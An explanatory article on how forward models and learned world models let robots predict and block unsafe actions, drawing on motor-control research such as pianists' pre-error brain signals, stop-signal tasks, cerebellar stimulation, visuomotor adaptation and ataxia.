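# Predictive self-models as a way for robots to catch their own unsafe actions

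## How bodies and robots predict the results of their own actions

A self-model is a robot's model of its own body and of what its commands do to that body. Some robots use one, often with a wider model of the scene, to predict the result of a movement before making it. Engineers hope that the same prediction can catch movements that would do damage. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) gives the example of a household robot that pulls a mug out of a cupboard too quickly, so that other dishes fall and break. By the time the robot's camera picks up the broken dishes, stopping is pointless. It may be too late to stop even before anything falls. In the paper's main example, a robot arm lifts an open bag of sweets by the bottom. Once the arm has yanked the bag upward, the sweets will spill however it slows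 or turns, although none has left the bag yet. To prevent the spill, the robot would have to predict it early enough to stop the pull before that point.

### Why a body has to predict

Most of the vocabulary for this problem comes from the study of human movement, where the basic difficulty is that sensation arrives late. Feedback from the body takes tens to hundreds of milliseconds to reach the central nervous system, according to Kakei, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Contribution of the Cerebellum to Predictive Motor Control*. Franklin and Wolpert (2011), in *Computational Mechanisms of Sensorimotor Control*, report that the fastest stretch reflexes take 10 to 40 ms, the version that passes through the cortex takes another 20 to 30 ms, and an involuntary response to something seen takes 110 to 150 ms. Movement commands are also delayed. A command from the motor cortex takes about 16 ms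 to reach the arm muscles, which need another 25 ms or so to build up force. A hand moving at one metre per second travels more than ten centimetres in the time of a visual response.

Late feedback makes movement unstable as well as slow. *Dysmetria and Errors in Predictions* (Cabaraux, Gandini and colleagues, 2020) describes a hand guided only by delayed sensation. When the hand reaches its target, the delayed signal still places it short, so the controller keeps pushing and the hand overshoots. The correction is also late and overshoots in the other direction, so the hand oscillates.

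*Error Correction, Sensory Prediction, and Adaptation in Motor Control* (Shadmehr, Smith and Krakauer, 2010) compares moving with delayed sensory feedback to using an unfamiliar shower. The water responds to the knob so late that the bather alternates between scalding and freezing. The bather can turn the knob a little and wait, which works but is slow, or can know beforehand what a given turn will do, as people do in their own showers. Waiting doesn't work for the quickest movements. A saccade, the jump of the eyes from one point to another, typically ends within 80 ms, before any sight of the result could guide it.

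### From command to correction

When the motor areas of the brain send a command to the muscles, they also send a copy of it, the efference copy, to regions that use it for prediction. There a forward model (probably located mainly in the cerebellum) combines the copy with an estimate of the body's current state and computes what should follow:

predicted next state = *f*(current state, command)

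Here *f* is the forward model, and the state is whatever describes the body for the purpose at hand, such as the position and speed of an arm. The predicted state implies a predicted sensation: where the hand should appear, what the fingertips should feel. None of this waits for the senses, so the brain can begin to adjust a movement on the strength of the prediction. A little later the real sensation arrives, and a subtraction gives the sensory prediction error:

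sensory prediction error = observed sensation − predicted sensation

In *The Forward Model*, Welniarz, Worbe and Gallea (2021) use "comparators" to mean the brain regions that compute the difference between predicted and actual sensory feedback. The difference is zero if the movement went exactly as predicted, but not if, for example, a neighbour bumps into someone who is writing between two narrow lines.

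The brain can use the error to correct its current estimate of the body's state. *Embodied sensorimotor control* (Almani, Lazzari and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard mathematical version, the Kalman filter, in which the new estimate is the forward model's prediction plus a weighted share of the error. The error gets more weight when sensation is more reliable relative to the prediction. Franklin and Wolpert point out that without this correction, the estimate from an imperfect forward model drifts away from the body's real state. The brain also uses the error to retrain the forward model, which, as Shadmehr and colleagues stress, loses its usefulness if it has a systematic bias.

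The forward model *f* can predict a whole trajectory if each predicted state is fed back into it with the next command. Predicting the outcome of a proposed action in this way, before carrying it out, is called lookahead. In the ordinary loop, comparing predictions with sensation corrects their drift. A proposed movement has not yet produced any sensation, so each predicted step builds on the error of the one before.

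An inverse model works in the opposite direction, taking a desired result, such as a path for the hand, and returning the command that would produce it. Kawato and Cortese (2021), in *From internal models toward metacognitive AI*, define forward and inverse models for any controlled object, whether a robot arm or a human body, and explain why forward models are easier to learn. The sensation that follows each movement gives the correct answer for a forward model to learn from. An inverse model would need the ideal command, which nothing in the brain supplies. The inverse problem can also have many solutions. Almani and colleagues note that a hand can reach a cup of coffee along infinitely many paths, and many robot arms can likewise reach the same point with infinitely many combinations of joint angles.

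A forward model is useful for catching a bad action because it predicts the result of any command, including an unsafe one. An inverse model instead takes a goal, such as getting the mug out, and returns a command for achieving it.

### The robotic counterparts

Robots have far less trouble with delay than bodies do. Shadmehr and colleagues note that nerve fibres carry signals more slowly than sound travels, whereas robots have faster wiring and controllers that can issue commands within microseconds. A robot needs prediction mainly because damage can become unavoidable before any sensor could detect it, as in the example of the bag of sweets.

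Recent control software also reintroduces some of the delay. A policy is the part of a robot's software that turns what it senses into actions, and many policies now output an action chunk, a short series of commands typically lasting a second or less. The robot carries out some or all of the chunk before it runs the policy on a new image. In an experiment on preventing a robot from spilling rice, reported in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025), the robot executed eight steps before it ran the policy again, so the policy itself could not react to anything that went wrong during those steps.

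The simplest forward model in robotics is a self-model in the narrow sense. *Body models in humans, animals, and robots* (Hoffmann, 2020) describes the one that engineers wrote for the iCub, a humanoid robot with the proportions of a four-year-old. Four numbers describe each link of the body. Multiplying matrices built from these numbers and the current joint angles gives the position of the hand. Finding the joint angles that put the hand in a desired position is harder. The iCub has seven joints in each arm and three more in the torso, so many postures put the hand in the same place, and a numerical optimiser has to choose among them. The forward model gives only the position of the hand and doesn't represent objects around the robot, such as dishes.

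A world model extends the prediction to the dishes. It is a learned model that predicts how a scene, including the robot, changes when the robot acts. Lu, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *World-Action Models for Robot Learning and Control*, write it as

ẑ<sub>t+1</sub> = *f*(z<sub>t</sub>, a<sub>t</sub>)

where a<sub>t</sub> is the action at time t and z<sub>t</sub> is the latent state, the compressed internal code in which the model represents the scene. This is the forward model's equation with the state of the scene in place of the state of the body. (Some world models skip the compressed code and predict camera images directly.) *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) adds a condition: a model that generates plausible future video does not qualify unless its predictions change with the robot's actions. For safety that condition is the one that counts. A model that predicts an intact shelf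 after a gentle pull and after a violent one may produce excellent video, and it is still no help in choosing between them.

A vision-language-action (VLA) policy, such as RT-2 or OpenVLA, maps camera images and a written instruction to robot commands, usually several at a time. In motor control terms, it is closest to an inverse model, since the instruction specifies a desired result and the network returns commands. Lu and colleagues describe most VLA policies as reactive. These policies learn which action tends to follow a given image and instruction, without explicitly modeling how a different action would have turned out.

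World-action models combine the two functions in one network, which generates both the robot's next actions and the video that should follow from them. Zhang, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *From World Models to World Action Models*, class such a network as a policy because its purpose is to act, whereas a world model controls nothing until an engineer adds a planner or controller. They also note that a world-action model need not contain a separate world model when it runs. Lu and colleagues distinguish forward dynamics, which predicts the future for a given action, from joint generation, which produces an action and a future together. Checking a proposed action requires forward dynamics, so a network that only does joint generation, with no separate world model, may have no ready way to predict the result of an action it did not propose.

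Neuroscientists have tried a similar merger. In *InFoRM*, de Graaf, Kloock and colleagues (2026) note that direct evidence is lacking for separate forward and inverse models in the brain. They recorded reaching movements from twelve volunteers, used a model of the body to derive muscle activity and sensory feedback, and trained a single network to output both. This network performed better than architectures with separate networks and needed fewer resources. The result makes a shared circuit in the brain a reasonable hypothesis, but a simulation cannot establish that one exists.

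The last component is the safety filter, a module that passes a proposed action if it assesses the action as safe and otherwise replaces it with a fallback, such as stopping or retreating. A filter can check the output of any of these policies, and the designs most relevant here use a world model to do so.

### Predicting, judging and comparing

Descriptions of these systems often treat predicting, judging and comparing as one task. In the mug example, *predicting* is computing, before the arm moves, that the pull will drag two bowls off the shelf. *Judging* is checking that outcome against a goal or a limit and finding that falling bowls are unacceptable. *Comparing* is checking the prediction against what then happens.

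A forward model only predicts the results of an action, so the limit separating safe results from unsafe ones has to come from somewhere else. Nakamura and colleagues, for instance, train a classifier on examples of safe and unsafe scenes and apply it to a world model's latent states.

Judging a movement by its goal and comparing its result with a prediction can give opposite answers. *Cerebellum, Predictions and Errors* (Popa and Ebner, 2019) describes an experiment in which people moved a cursor to a target while the experimenters rotated the cursor's path by a constant angle from the path of the hand. Soon after the rotation began, the experimenters told the participants to aim to one side to cancel it. The cursor immediately landed on the target, leaving almost no task error. But the sensory prediction error was at its largest, because the cursor still did not go where the hand went.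 Over the following trials, the participants adapted to that error without meaning to, and the cursor gradually drifted away from the target.

The opposite combination, a correct prediction of a bad result, is the one that matters for safety.

| | Harmless result | Harmful result |
|---|---|---|
| **Expected** | The mug comes out cleanly, as predicted. There is no prediction error and no reason to stop. | The bowls fall, as predicted. There is no prediction error here either. Only a limit on falling bowls, applied beforehand, would have stopped the arm. |
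| **Unexpected** | The mug is lighter than predicted and the hand rises too fast, but it touches nothing. The prediction error is large and the damage nil. | The mug sticks, jerks free and sweeps the bowls off the shelf. The prediction error is large, and may come too late to help. |

A robot that stopped only on prediction error would break the bowls in the top right cell without warning. Human perception, if anything, has a similar bias. When people touch their left hand with their right, the touch feels weaker than an identical touch from outside and evokes a weaker response in the brain, according to studies cited in *Brief Temporal Perturbations in Somatosensory Reafference Disrupt Perceptual and Neural Attenuation*. The brain weakens sensations that match its predictions, regardless of whether the result was good, and this frees attention for outside events.

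The jobs also differ in timing. A robot can finish predicting and judging before it moves, but its judgment then depends on the prediction being right. It can compare the prediction with what actually happens only once the movement is under way. That may still be in time to prevent an accident, because a pull lasts many time steps and an error in the first few may show up before the bowls reach the edge.

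Roboticists disagree about how far a robot can rely on its own predictions for safety. Nakamura and colleagues' work supports the view that a learned world model predicts well enough to block many harmful actions before they happen. Sceptics worry that such a check inherits the model's errors without any warning. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, did find released world models predicting something like success for actions that had verifiably failed. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, would rely on measured prediction error, making the robot more cautious as observations depart from what its world model predicted. Others hold that the final decision about safety should not rest on a learned prediction, and that a robot needs a separate safeguard that still works when the model is wrong.

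## What motor-control experiments show about catching errors early

A pianist playing a fast passage has to send the command for each note before hearing the previous one. This makes piano playing a good way to test whether the brain registers some movement errors before they are complete, and several laboratories have recorded pianists' brain activity around the moment of a wrong note.

### Wrong notes at the piano

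Maidhof, Rieger and colleagues (2009), in *Nobody Is Perfect*, tested ten conservatory students who had trained for more than fifteen years on average. The pianists played scale-like patterns blindfolded and from memory, with both hands in parallel an octave apart. Sixty scalp electrodes recorded the brain's electrical activity (electroencephalography, or EEG), while a digital piano logged when each key went down and how fast. The researchers counted a keystroke as an error only if one hand hit a wrong key while the other hit the right one, and if it followed a full second of correct playing. That left about 62 errors per pianist to compare with some 680 correct keystrokes.

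On average, the recordings showed a more negative voltage before wrong notes than before correct ones. This difference, now called the pre-error negativity, was largest about 100 ms before the piano registered the key press. Wrong keys also went down more slowly, at 59 on the piano's speed scale of 0 to 127 compared with 64 for correct keys, so the wrong notes were quieter. They also came later, 407 ms after the previous note, compared with 367 ms between correct notes. Both hands were late, presumably because hands playing in parallel tend to keep together, but only the hand that made the mistake pressed more softly.

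Maidhof and colleagues think that a forward model predicted the outcome of the keystroke, and that a mismatch between this prediction and the intended note triggered an attempt to hold the finger back. They argue against several other explanations. If the voltage came from controlling the muscles, it should have been stronger on one side of the head, since each half of the brain moves the opposite hand. They found no such difference, but only seven pianists made enough errors for that test, which is too few to rule out a modest one. If the pianists had remembered the wrong note, both hands should have played it. A lapse of attention would probably show up earlier, and as a weaker negative voltage instead of a stronger one.

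The pianists still played the wrong note in all of these cases, partly because of the method. The researchers had told them to carry on after a mistake, and counted a keystroke as an error only if it pressed a wrong key. If a pianist caught an error completely, the resulting note, perhaps a late one, would have counted as correct. The experiment therefore can't show how often early detection prevents an error. It also relies on averages over dozens of errors per person, so it doesn't show that the signal is strong enough to identify a single wrong note.

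The difference in tempo is a more serious problem. At these speeds the brain is still responding to one note when it prepares the next. Wrong notes came after a longer gap, so the two responses overlapped differently, and that alone might produce a difference in voltage. Maidhof, Pitkäniemi and Tervaniemi (2013), in *Predictive error detection in pianists*, tried to remove this confound. In ten pianists playing five-finger patterns with the right hand at nearly eight notes a second, they compared the wrong notes only with correct notes that came after a similar gap, within 5 ms of the wrong notes' average. A similar negative voltage appeared about 60 ms before the key press, but the evidence for it was weaker (p = 0.058, just above the usual threshold of 0.05). The paper's abstract reports the effect as present, but a safer conclusion is that tempo does not obviously explain it away and that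 ten pianists are too few to settle the matter.

The same experiment complicates the idea that the pianists foresaw their errors. Cameras tracked their fingertips, which touched the key about 50 to 60 ms before the piano registered the press. When the researchers aligned the brain recordings to the moment of touch, the recordings for wrong and right notes did not differ before contact, but a small difference appeared about 40 ms after it. Two random batches of correct notes showed a statistically similar difference at that point, so Maidhof and colleagues call the finding tentative. If it holds, the brain may detect a wrong note during the movement, by comparing the touch it predicted with the touch it felt, rather than forecasting the error beforehand. That is still early enough to soften the note.

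The last *correct* note before an error also came with a similar negative voltage, and in that case the voltage began before the finger touched the key. The monitoring system may have detected a planning problem that had not yet produced a wrong note. The voltage might also accompany whatever disturbance leads to errors, without being a detection signal.

The review *Error monitoring in musicians* (Maidhof, 2013) reports that several studies found the pre-error negativity, and that it appeared earlier before the key press at slow tempos than at fast ones. Herrojo Ruiz and colleagues found it even with the piano's sound switched off, so it did not depend on hearing the notes. They also found that activity in two frontal regions of the brain became more synchronised about 100 ms before an error. Larger increases in synchrony went with quieter wrong notes, which supports a link between early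 detection and correction. It remains unclear whether the pre-error negativity is the error signal or the start of the correction.

### How late a movement can be cancelled

Researchers use stop-signal tasks to find out how late a person can stop a movement, something the pianists were not trying to do. In these tasks, a participant prepares or begins a movement and sometimes gets a signal to hold back. Schultze-Kraft and colleagues (2016) turned the task into a game against a computer. *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface*, an overview by members of the same group, describes the game in detail.

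Ten people sat facing a light and could press a button on the floor with a foot whenever they liked. They won a point if they pressed it while the light was green and lost one if the light had turned red. A computer monitored their EEG for the readiness potential, a slow negative voltage that can start more than a second before a voluntary movement, and turned the light red when it detected one. Electrodes on the calf recorded when the muscles became active.

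When the red light came more than about 200 ms before the first muscle activity, people hardly ever moved. When it came later, they could not help starting to move. Some still aborted the movement before the foot pressed the button, but this became gradually less likely the later the light changed. The group calls the 200 ms mark the point of no return. It varies from one movement to the next, and the group doubts that anyone could determine it for a single movement.

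The trials in which nobody moved are hard to interpret, because the computer may have predicted a movement that was never coming. The group therefore looked for a second sign of preparation in the EEG, one that comes from a different source in the brain. They found it in those trials, but not in trials where the red light had come on at random. This suggests that in at least some of the trials without movement, people had prepared to move and then cancelled.

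Other methods give somewhat different limits. Matsuhashi and Hallett put the point of no return at about 130 ms before the action, according to *Probing for Intentions*. In *Force monitoring reveals single trial dynamics of motor control*, a 2024 stop-signal study, the limit is a level of activity rather than a time. People who stop successfully often show some muscle activity first, and a visible movement follows only if that activity passes a threshold. The study found a corresponding threshold in the force participants applied to a sensor.

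A warning 100 ms before a key press looks late by these standards. The comparison is rough, because the duel experiment measured time back from the first muscle activity in the leg and the piano studies from the key press. Part of the 200 ms is also the time taken to see the red light, a delay that a signal from within the brain would avoid. The softer wrong notes still look much like the aborted foot movements, in that the warning came too late to prevent the movement from starting but early enough to change how it ended.

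How much a softer or slower movement helps depends on the kind of harm. Pressing a key more softly makes a wrong note less noticeable, and slowing an arm makes a collision less violent, but neither would save Nakamura and colleagues' bag of sweets, which has its own point of no return.

### Do healthy people use forward models?

The piano results are consistent with a forward model but do not prove that people have one. Much of the other evidence comes from the fact that touch feels weaker when people produce it themselves, as when they try to tickle themselves. The force-matching task measures this effect without asking people to rate what they feel. A participant feels a reference force and then reproduces it, either by pressing directly on their own body or by controlling a robot that does the pressing. *Active inference, sensory attenuation and illusions* (Brown, Adams and colleagues,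 2013) summarizes this research and reports that people use more force when they press directly. The self-applied force feels weaker, so they press harder to match the reference.

On the standard account, self-touch feels weak because the forward model predicts it, leaving little prediction error. Experiments support this account by showing that the effect changes when the touch is delayed or rotated relative to the movement. Either change makes the prediction wrong but leaves the touch itself much the same.

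Brown and colleagues object that the account confuses a prediction error with a perception. In most theories of perception that use prediction errors, the brain uses the error to update its estimate of the world, and the person feels that estimate. A small error means the estimate was right, which is no reason for it to feel faint. They also cite experiments in which the size of the error did not seem to matter. Making a self-produced sound less predictable did not change how much the brain dampened it. Dampening also occurred when a movement that should have ended in a touch did not, despite the large prediction error.

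Experiments with touches applied by someone else give strong evidence against the idea that a forward model cancels sensation during movement. People also become less sensitive to these touches when they move, and the reduction can begin up to 400 ms before the movement does. A forward model works from the person's own commands, so it can't predict these touches and can't be cancelling them.

Brown and colleagues' alternative is active inference, a theory in which perception and movement are two ways of reducing prediction error. To move an arm, the brain predicts the sensations of a moving arm, and reflexes contract the muscles until the prediction comes true. At first, however, sensory signals indicate that the arm is still. If the brain gave those signals full weight, it would abandon the prediction and the arm would not move. The brain therefore gives sensory evidence less weight during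 movement, which makes touch feel weaker whatever its source. Simulations of this process reproduced the results of the force-matching task almost exactly.

A simulation that fits the data does not show that the brain works the same way, and the effects of delay and rotation suggest that at least some of the dampening is specific to the predicted touch. Both mechanisms may operate together. But given the objections, the weak feeling of self-touch is poor evidence for a forward model that subtracts predictions from sensations. If active inference is right that moving requires the brain to discount its senses, safety suffers because people are worse at noticing unexpected contact while they move, which is when they are most likely to cause it.

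Experiments that disrupt the cerebellum provide stronger evidence for forward models. In *Disruption of State Estimation in the Human Lateral Cerebellum*, Miall, Christensen and colleagues (2007) used transcranial magnetic stimulation, in which a coil next to the head briefly disturbs the brain tissue beneath it. Participants moved their right hand slowly to the right while goggles blocked their view. At an unpredictable time, a sound told them to reach quickly for a target they had seen before they started moving. To aim correctly, they had to know where their moving hand was at that instant. On a random half of the trials, the coil delivered three pulses over the right side of the cerebellum in the 150 ms after the sound.

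The pulses made the reaches start about 5 degrees off course, in a direction that would have been correct if the hand had been further to the left. The researchers traced back along each participant's path to find the hand position that would explain the error. On average, the hand had been there 138 ms earlier. When another group began by moving to the left, the error reversed, and the same calculation gave 134 ms. When participants held the hand still before reaching, so that earlier information about its position was still accurate, pulses over the cerebellum had no more effect than pulses over the neck or other control sites.

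The startling noise of the pulses does not seem to explain the change in the direction of the reach. The pulses shortened reaction times by about 90 ms, so each reach began sooner and from a point further left, but a startling noise alone shortened them by almost as much without changing the direction. The results from the still hand also make it unlikely that the pulses disrupted an inverse model, because that should have spoiled reaches from a standstill too. The simplest explanation is that the cerebellum normally keeps the estimate of the arm's position up to date, and that when it is disrupted, the brain has to rely on old information. That information could plausibly be 138 ms old, given how late sensory signals arrive.

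Miall and colleagues' experiment concerns the arm's *present* position. It shows that the brain fills in the last seventh of a second of a movement already under way, which is a much smaller task than predicting the outcome of an action that has not begun. The participants' reaches were well aimed for an outdated estimate of the arm's position. A robot that predicts the result of an action from an outdated estimate of its own state could likewise get a wrong answer from an accurate model.

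### When prediction error works against the goal

Mazzoni and Krakauer (2006) ran the rotated-cursor experiment in which people drifted away from a target they had already learned to hit. *Contributions of implicit and explicit memories to sensorimotor adaptation of movement extent* describes how participants used wrist movements to send a cursor from the centre of a screen to targets spaced 45 degrees apart. The experimenters rotated the cursor's movement 45 degrees counterclockwise and told one group to cancel the rotation by aiming for the neighbouring target in the clockwise direction.

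A control group adapted without being given a strategy. According to *Understanding implicit and explicit sensorimotor learning through neural dynamics*, the two groups' reach directions changed by the same amount between the start and end of learning. The same learning moved the control group's reaches closer to the target and the other group's reaches farther from it.

*Competition between parallel sensorimotor learning systems* (Albert, Jang and colleagues, 2022) gives equations for two kinds of error. The task error is the angle between the cursor and the target. The sensory prediction error is the angle between the cursor and the direction the person aimed.

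task error = rotation − (strategy + implicit adaptation)

sensory prediction error = rotation − implicit adaptation

Here *strategy* is the angle by which a person deliberately aims to one side, and *implicit adaptation* is the further change in hand direction that happens unintentionally. Only the first equation includes the strategy. The 10 degrees of implicit adaptation in the following illustration is an invented figure.

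| Stage | Strategy | Implicit adaptation | Task error | Sensory prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rotation begins | 0° | 0° | 45° | 45° |
| The person applies the strategy | 45° | 0° | 0° | 45° |
| Implicit adaptation builds up | 45° | 10° | −10° | 35° |
| The person reduces the strategy | 35° | 10° | 0° | 35° |

In the second row, the person has solved the task, but the cursor still lands 45 degrees from where they aimed. The implicit system treats this difference as an error and shifts the hand further clockwise. By the third row, the cursor misses the target on the other side, even though the prediction error causing the shift has shrunk. Someone who judged performance by prediction error alone would conclude that it was improving.

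The fourth row corresponds to a later finding. Popa and Ebner report that when Taylor and Ivry extended the training by many trials, the drift levelled off and then reversed. The explanation that best fits is that people gradually adjusted their strategy to compensate for the implicit change. *Flexible Cognitive Strategies during Motor Learning*, the paper on that experiment, reports that implicit learning can override a strategy, but that a flexible strategy can restore success when implicit learning goes wrong. People recovered because they were also keeping track of the goal.

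Researchers have since disagreed about whether task error drives implicit learning too. If only sensory prediction error drives it, the final amount of implicit adaptation should be a fixed fraction of the rotation, whatever strategy a person uses. If task error drives it, a good strategy removes some of the error from which the implicit system would have learned. Albert and colleagues write the two possibilities as

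implicit adaptation = *k* × rotation

implicit adaptation = *k* × (rotation − strategy)

where *k* depends on how strongly a person learns from each error and how quickly the learning fades. In earlier data that they reanalysed, separate groups faced rotations of 20, 40 and 60 degrees. Implicit adaptation stayed at about 10 degrees in all three, which contradicts the first equation. The second equation explains it, because people's strategies had grown almost as fast as the rotation. Albert and colleagues then introduced a 60-degree rotation in four steps, so that strategies lagged further behind, and implicit adaptation grew with each step, as the second equation predicts. They had calculated strategy by subtracting implicit adaptation from total adaptation, which could have built in the result, but a version of the analysis that avoided the subtraction gave nearly the same predictions.

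Tsay, Haith and colleagues (2022), in *Interactions between sensory prediction error and task error during implicit motor learning*, tested task error in isolation. They sent the cursor straight to the original target but moved the target aside just after the hand set off. Participants missed the target, but the cursor went where they expected, so there was no sensory prediction error, and their next reach did not change. The result was the same in an online test of 87 people who saw no cursor at all. When there was a sensory prediction error, moving the target reduced how much people learned from it, by 13% if the target jumped to the cursor's position and by 33% if it jumped past the cursor. Making the target flicker in place also reduced learning, so part of the effect is probably distraction.

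The two papers conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Tsay and colleagues' result does not rule out learning from other kinds of task error, because a target that visibly jumps away may not seem like the participant's own mistake. Albert and colleagues accept that sensory prediction error contributes when people can see several landmarks, as they could in Mazzoni and Krakauer's ring of targets. *Understanding implicit sensorimotor adaptation as a process of proprioceptive re-alignment* proposes a third explanation, that implicit adaptation corrects a mismatch in where people feel their hand to be. None of these explanations removes the problem Mazzoni and Krakauer found, which is that a system that learns from prediction error can make its predictions more accurate while its actions get worse.

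### Correcting without knowing it

The drift in these experiments was involuntary. Tsay and colleagues told participants to ignore the cursor and reach straight for the original target, but the participants' hands still drifted.

Fourneret and Jeannerod (1998) showed that people can also be unaware of corrections they make within a single movement. Participants drew a line straight ahead to a target. They could not see their hand, only the line, which a computer bent to one side by up to 10 degrees. They kept the visible line straight by steering the hand the other way. When asked where the hand had gone, they reported a path much closer to straight ahead than the one it had taken, even though their motor systems had registered the discrepancy well enough to correct it.

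Wolpe and Rowe's *Beyond the “urge to move”* (2014) describes a distinction that may help explain this. The low-level *feeling* of having caused a movement probably depends on sensorimotor signals, such as the match between predicted and actual sensation. The explicit *judgement* "I did that" also draws on context. In Fourneret and Jeannerod's task, the line went where the person meant it to go, which supported that judgement.

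Awareness of an error also seems to come late. About 280 ms after a wrong note, the pianists in the 2009 study showed a positive voltage that many researchers associate with consciously recognising an error, although it may partly be a reaction to an unexpected sound. By then the finger had slowed down and the note had sounded. People may also become aware of their intention to move late. Wolpe and Rowe report that people in Benjamin Libet's experiments placed their urge to move about 200 ms before the movement, close to the point of no return in the duel. That closeness may mean little, because people estimated the time by reading a clock while introspecting, and their estimates differed widely.

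The human evidence is therefore stronger for fast, partial and often unconscious correction than for a veto. The pianists' brains seem to have registered errors that the pianists still made, and the people in the duel cancelled movements in response to a light. None of these experiments showed someone cancelling a movement because a forward model had predicted a bad result. People may well do this, but experimenters have little to measure when a movement is cancelled.

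## What happens when people's self-prediction fails

Failed predictions are easier to study than cancelled movements because they may show up in what people do or say. A hand may overshoot its target every time, or a patient may report lifting an arm that has not moved. Researchers have explained three disorders partly as failures of self-prediction. The first is cerebellar ataxia, a loss of coordination that follows damage to the cerebellum. The second is delusions of control in schizophrenia, in which people feel that someone else is making their movements. The third is anosognosia for hemiplegia, in which people do not know that they are paralysed on one side of the body.

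A very simple monitor helps to show how these might differ. It predicts the result of each movement, measures what happens and raises an alarm if the two are too far apart:

prediction = actual result + bias + noise

alarm if |observation − prediction| > threshold

The bias is an error of the same size and direction every time, while the noise varies from one movement to the next and averages out to zero. A monitor based on self-prediction works badly if the bias or the noise is large, or if the threshold is so high that even a large mismatch raises no alarm. Ataxia looks like a problem with bias, delusions of control with noise, and anosognosia with the threshold. There are competing explanations for all three disorders, and none of them fits the formula neatly.

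### Ataxia and the wrong arm

Doctors test for ataxia by asking patients to touch their own nose. Cabaraux and colleagues describe how the finger starts in the right direction, passes the nose, hits the cheek and swings back and forth a few times before reaching the nose. Other patients stop short of the target, and some do both. *Mechanisms of human cerebellar dysmetria* (Manto, 2009) reports that the errors are larger when patients move as fast as they can, and that adding mass to the limb increases overshoot. A brain with an accurate model of the arm should be able to compensate for the extra mass.

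*Predicting and correcting ataxia using a model of cerebellar function* (Bhanpuri, Okamura and Bastian, 2014) proposes that the patients' brains misjudge the arm's inertia, which is its resistance to speeding up or slowing down. According to the review *The mystery of the cerebellum*, underestimating inertia leads to an overshoot. An arm that is heavier than expected is also harder to get moving, but the underestimate plausibly does most of its harm at the end of a fast reach, because the muscles that brake the arm have to start work before feedback can guide them.

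Bhanpuri and colleagues showed that a mathematical model with an incorrect estimate of the arm's inertia could reproduce the single-joint reaches of ten patients. They then produced similar errors in eleven healthy people. Finally, they used a robotic exoskeleton, a frame that holds the arm and applies forces to it, to change the effective inertia of each patient's arm by an amount chosen for that patient. The patients' reaches became more accurate (p < 0.02).

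The robot made the patient's arm move more like their internal model of it, without repairing the model itself. The compensation had to be tailored to each patient, since a force that helps someone who overshoots would presumably make things worse for someone who stops short.

The patients' improvement is consistent with a biased model of the arm but doesn't prove it, because a lighter arm is easier to stop and might help a patient who brakes late for any reason. The errors in healthy people show only that a mismatch between model and arm can cause similar misses, not that it causes the patients' misses.

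People with cerebellar ataxia can see their misses clearly but mostly don't learn from them. *Feedback and feedforward control are differentially delayed in cerebellar ataxia*, a 2025 study, describes how they make strong corrections during a movement, much as healthy people do, but fail to adapt when a new demand is predictable and repeats. The usual interpretation is that they cannot use their errors to update their internal models, which would explain why rehabilitation training often does little for them.

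In *Cerebellar patients have intact feedback control that can be leveraged to improve reaching*, Zimmet and colleagues (2020) tested error correction separately. Eleven patients and eleven healthy people of similar age bent and straightened one elbow to keep a cursor on a moving target. The target's path was the sum of fifteen sine waves, which made it very hard to anticipate. The cursor moved 35% farther than the hand in some trials and 35% less far in others, and both groups adjusted the size of their movements by about the same amount. The patients could evidently see an error and respond in proportion to it.

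But the patients responded late. In the models that best fitted Zimmet and colleagues' data, healthy people followed their own arm with no delay, while patients had a delay of about 140 to 180 ms. Miall and colleagues' magnetic pulses made healthy people's estimate of their hand position lag by a similar amount, 138 ms. The two figures come from different tasks and calculations, so the match may be partly luck, but relying on old sensory information would explain both. Zimmet and colleagues then shifted the cursor by an amount that depended on the arm's acceleration, so that it could run ahead of the arm. This crude substitute for a forward model made the patients' reaches more accurate.

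The deficit also appears when patients track a *predictable* target. Kakei and colleagues had 19 patients and 13 healthy people follow a steadily moving target with the wrist, and compared their wrist muscle activity with the movement. In healthy people, the smooth part of the movement depended on the target's speed as well as its position, which let the wrist keep pace. Speed contributed less in patients, and the less it contributed, the less accurately they tracked.

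These studies agree that prediction is at fault but disagree about how it fails. Bhanpuri and colleagues' patients have a forward model with an incorrect parameter, whereas the model that fits Zimmet and colleagues' patients has no predictor. Each account could be right for different patients or tasks. Zimmet and colleagues also mention that a faulty model might distort the patient's sense of where the limb is, which would be worse than having no model.

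The main objection to the inertia account is that it is based on movements of one joint. In ordinary reaching, the upper arm and forearm exert forces on each other as they swing, and the brain has to allow for these forces too. In *Cerebellar Reaching Ataxia is Exacerbated by Timing Demands and Assistive Interaction Torques*, Oh, Cao and colleagues (2025) had people reach in virtual reality for targets that required different combinations of shoulder and elbow movement. The early errors depended on when each joint had to start and how fast it had to move, and they were worst when the joints had to move in opposite directions. A single wrong value for inertia does not obviously produce that pattern. A forward model can also be wrong about timing, but then "biased model" means much more than a wrong estimate of inertia. Cabaraux and colleagues, who favour the forward-model explanation, concede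 that there is still no agreement on the mechanism, more than a century after Joseph Babinski first described these errors in 1899.

### Delusions of control and imprecise predictions

One patient quoted by Moore (2016), in *What Is the Sense of Agency and Why Does it Matter?*, said, "my fingers pick up the pen, but I don't control them". Such movements are usually ordinary, and Teufel, Kingdon and colleagues (2010), in *Deficits in sensory prediction are related to delusional ideation in healthy individuals*, point out that they match what the patient intended to do. The patient can therefore form an intention and carry it out, but does not register the result as their own doing.

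Under the proposed mechanism, the feeling of having caused a movement probably depends on a match between predicted and actual sensation. If the prediction is poor, the sensations of an ordinary arm movement are surprising, much as they would be if someone else had moved the arm. After enough such surprises, a person might begin to think an outside agent is a reasonable explanation.

The early evidence came from errors that people correct before they can see them. Malenka and colleagues in 1982, and Frith and Done in 1989, gave patients tasks in which a wrong joystick movement had no visible effect at first. Healthy people often reverse such a movement at once, which requires them to monitor it internally. The pianists who softened their wrong notes seem to have made the same kind of fast correction. Patients with schizophrenia corrected their errors less often. In Frith and Done's study,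 only patients with experiences of alien control had this problem, and they corrected their errors well enough when they could see them. However, patients may fail to correct an error for many reasons, including slowness and inattention, and these experiments did not measure their predictions.

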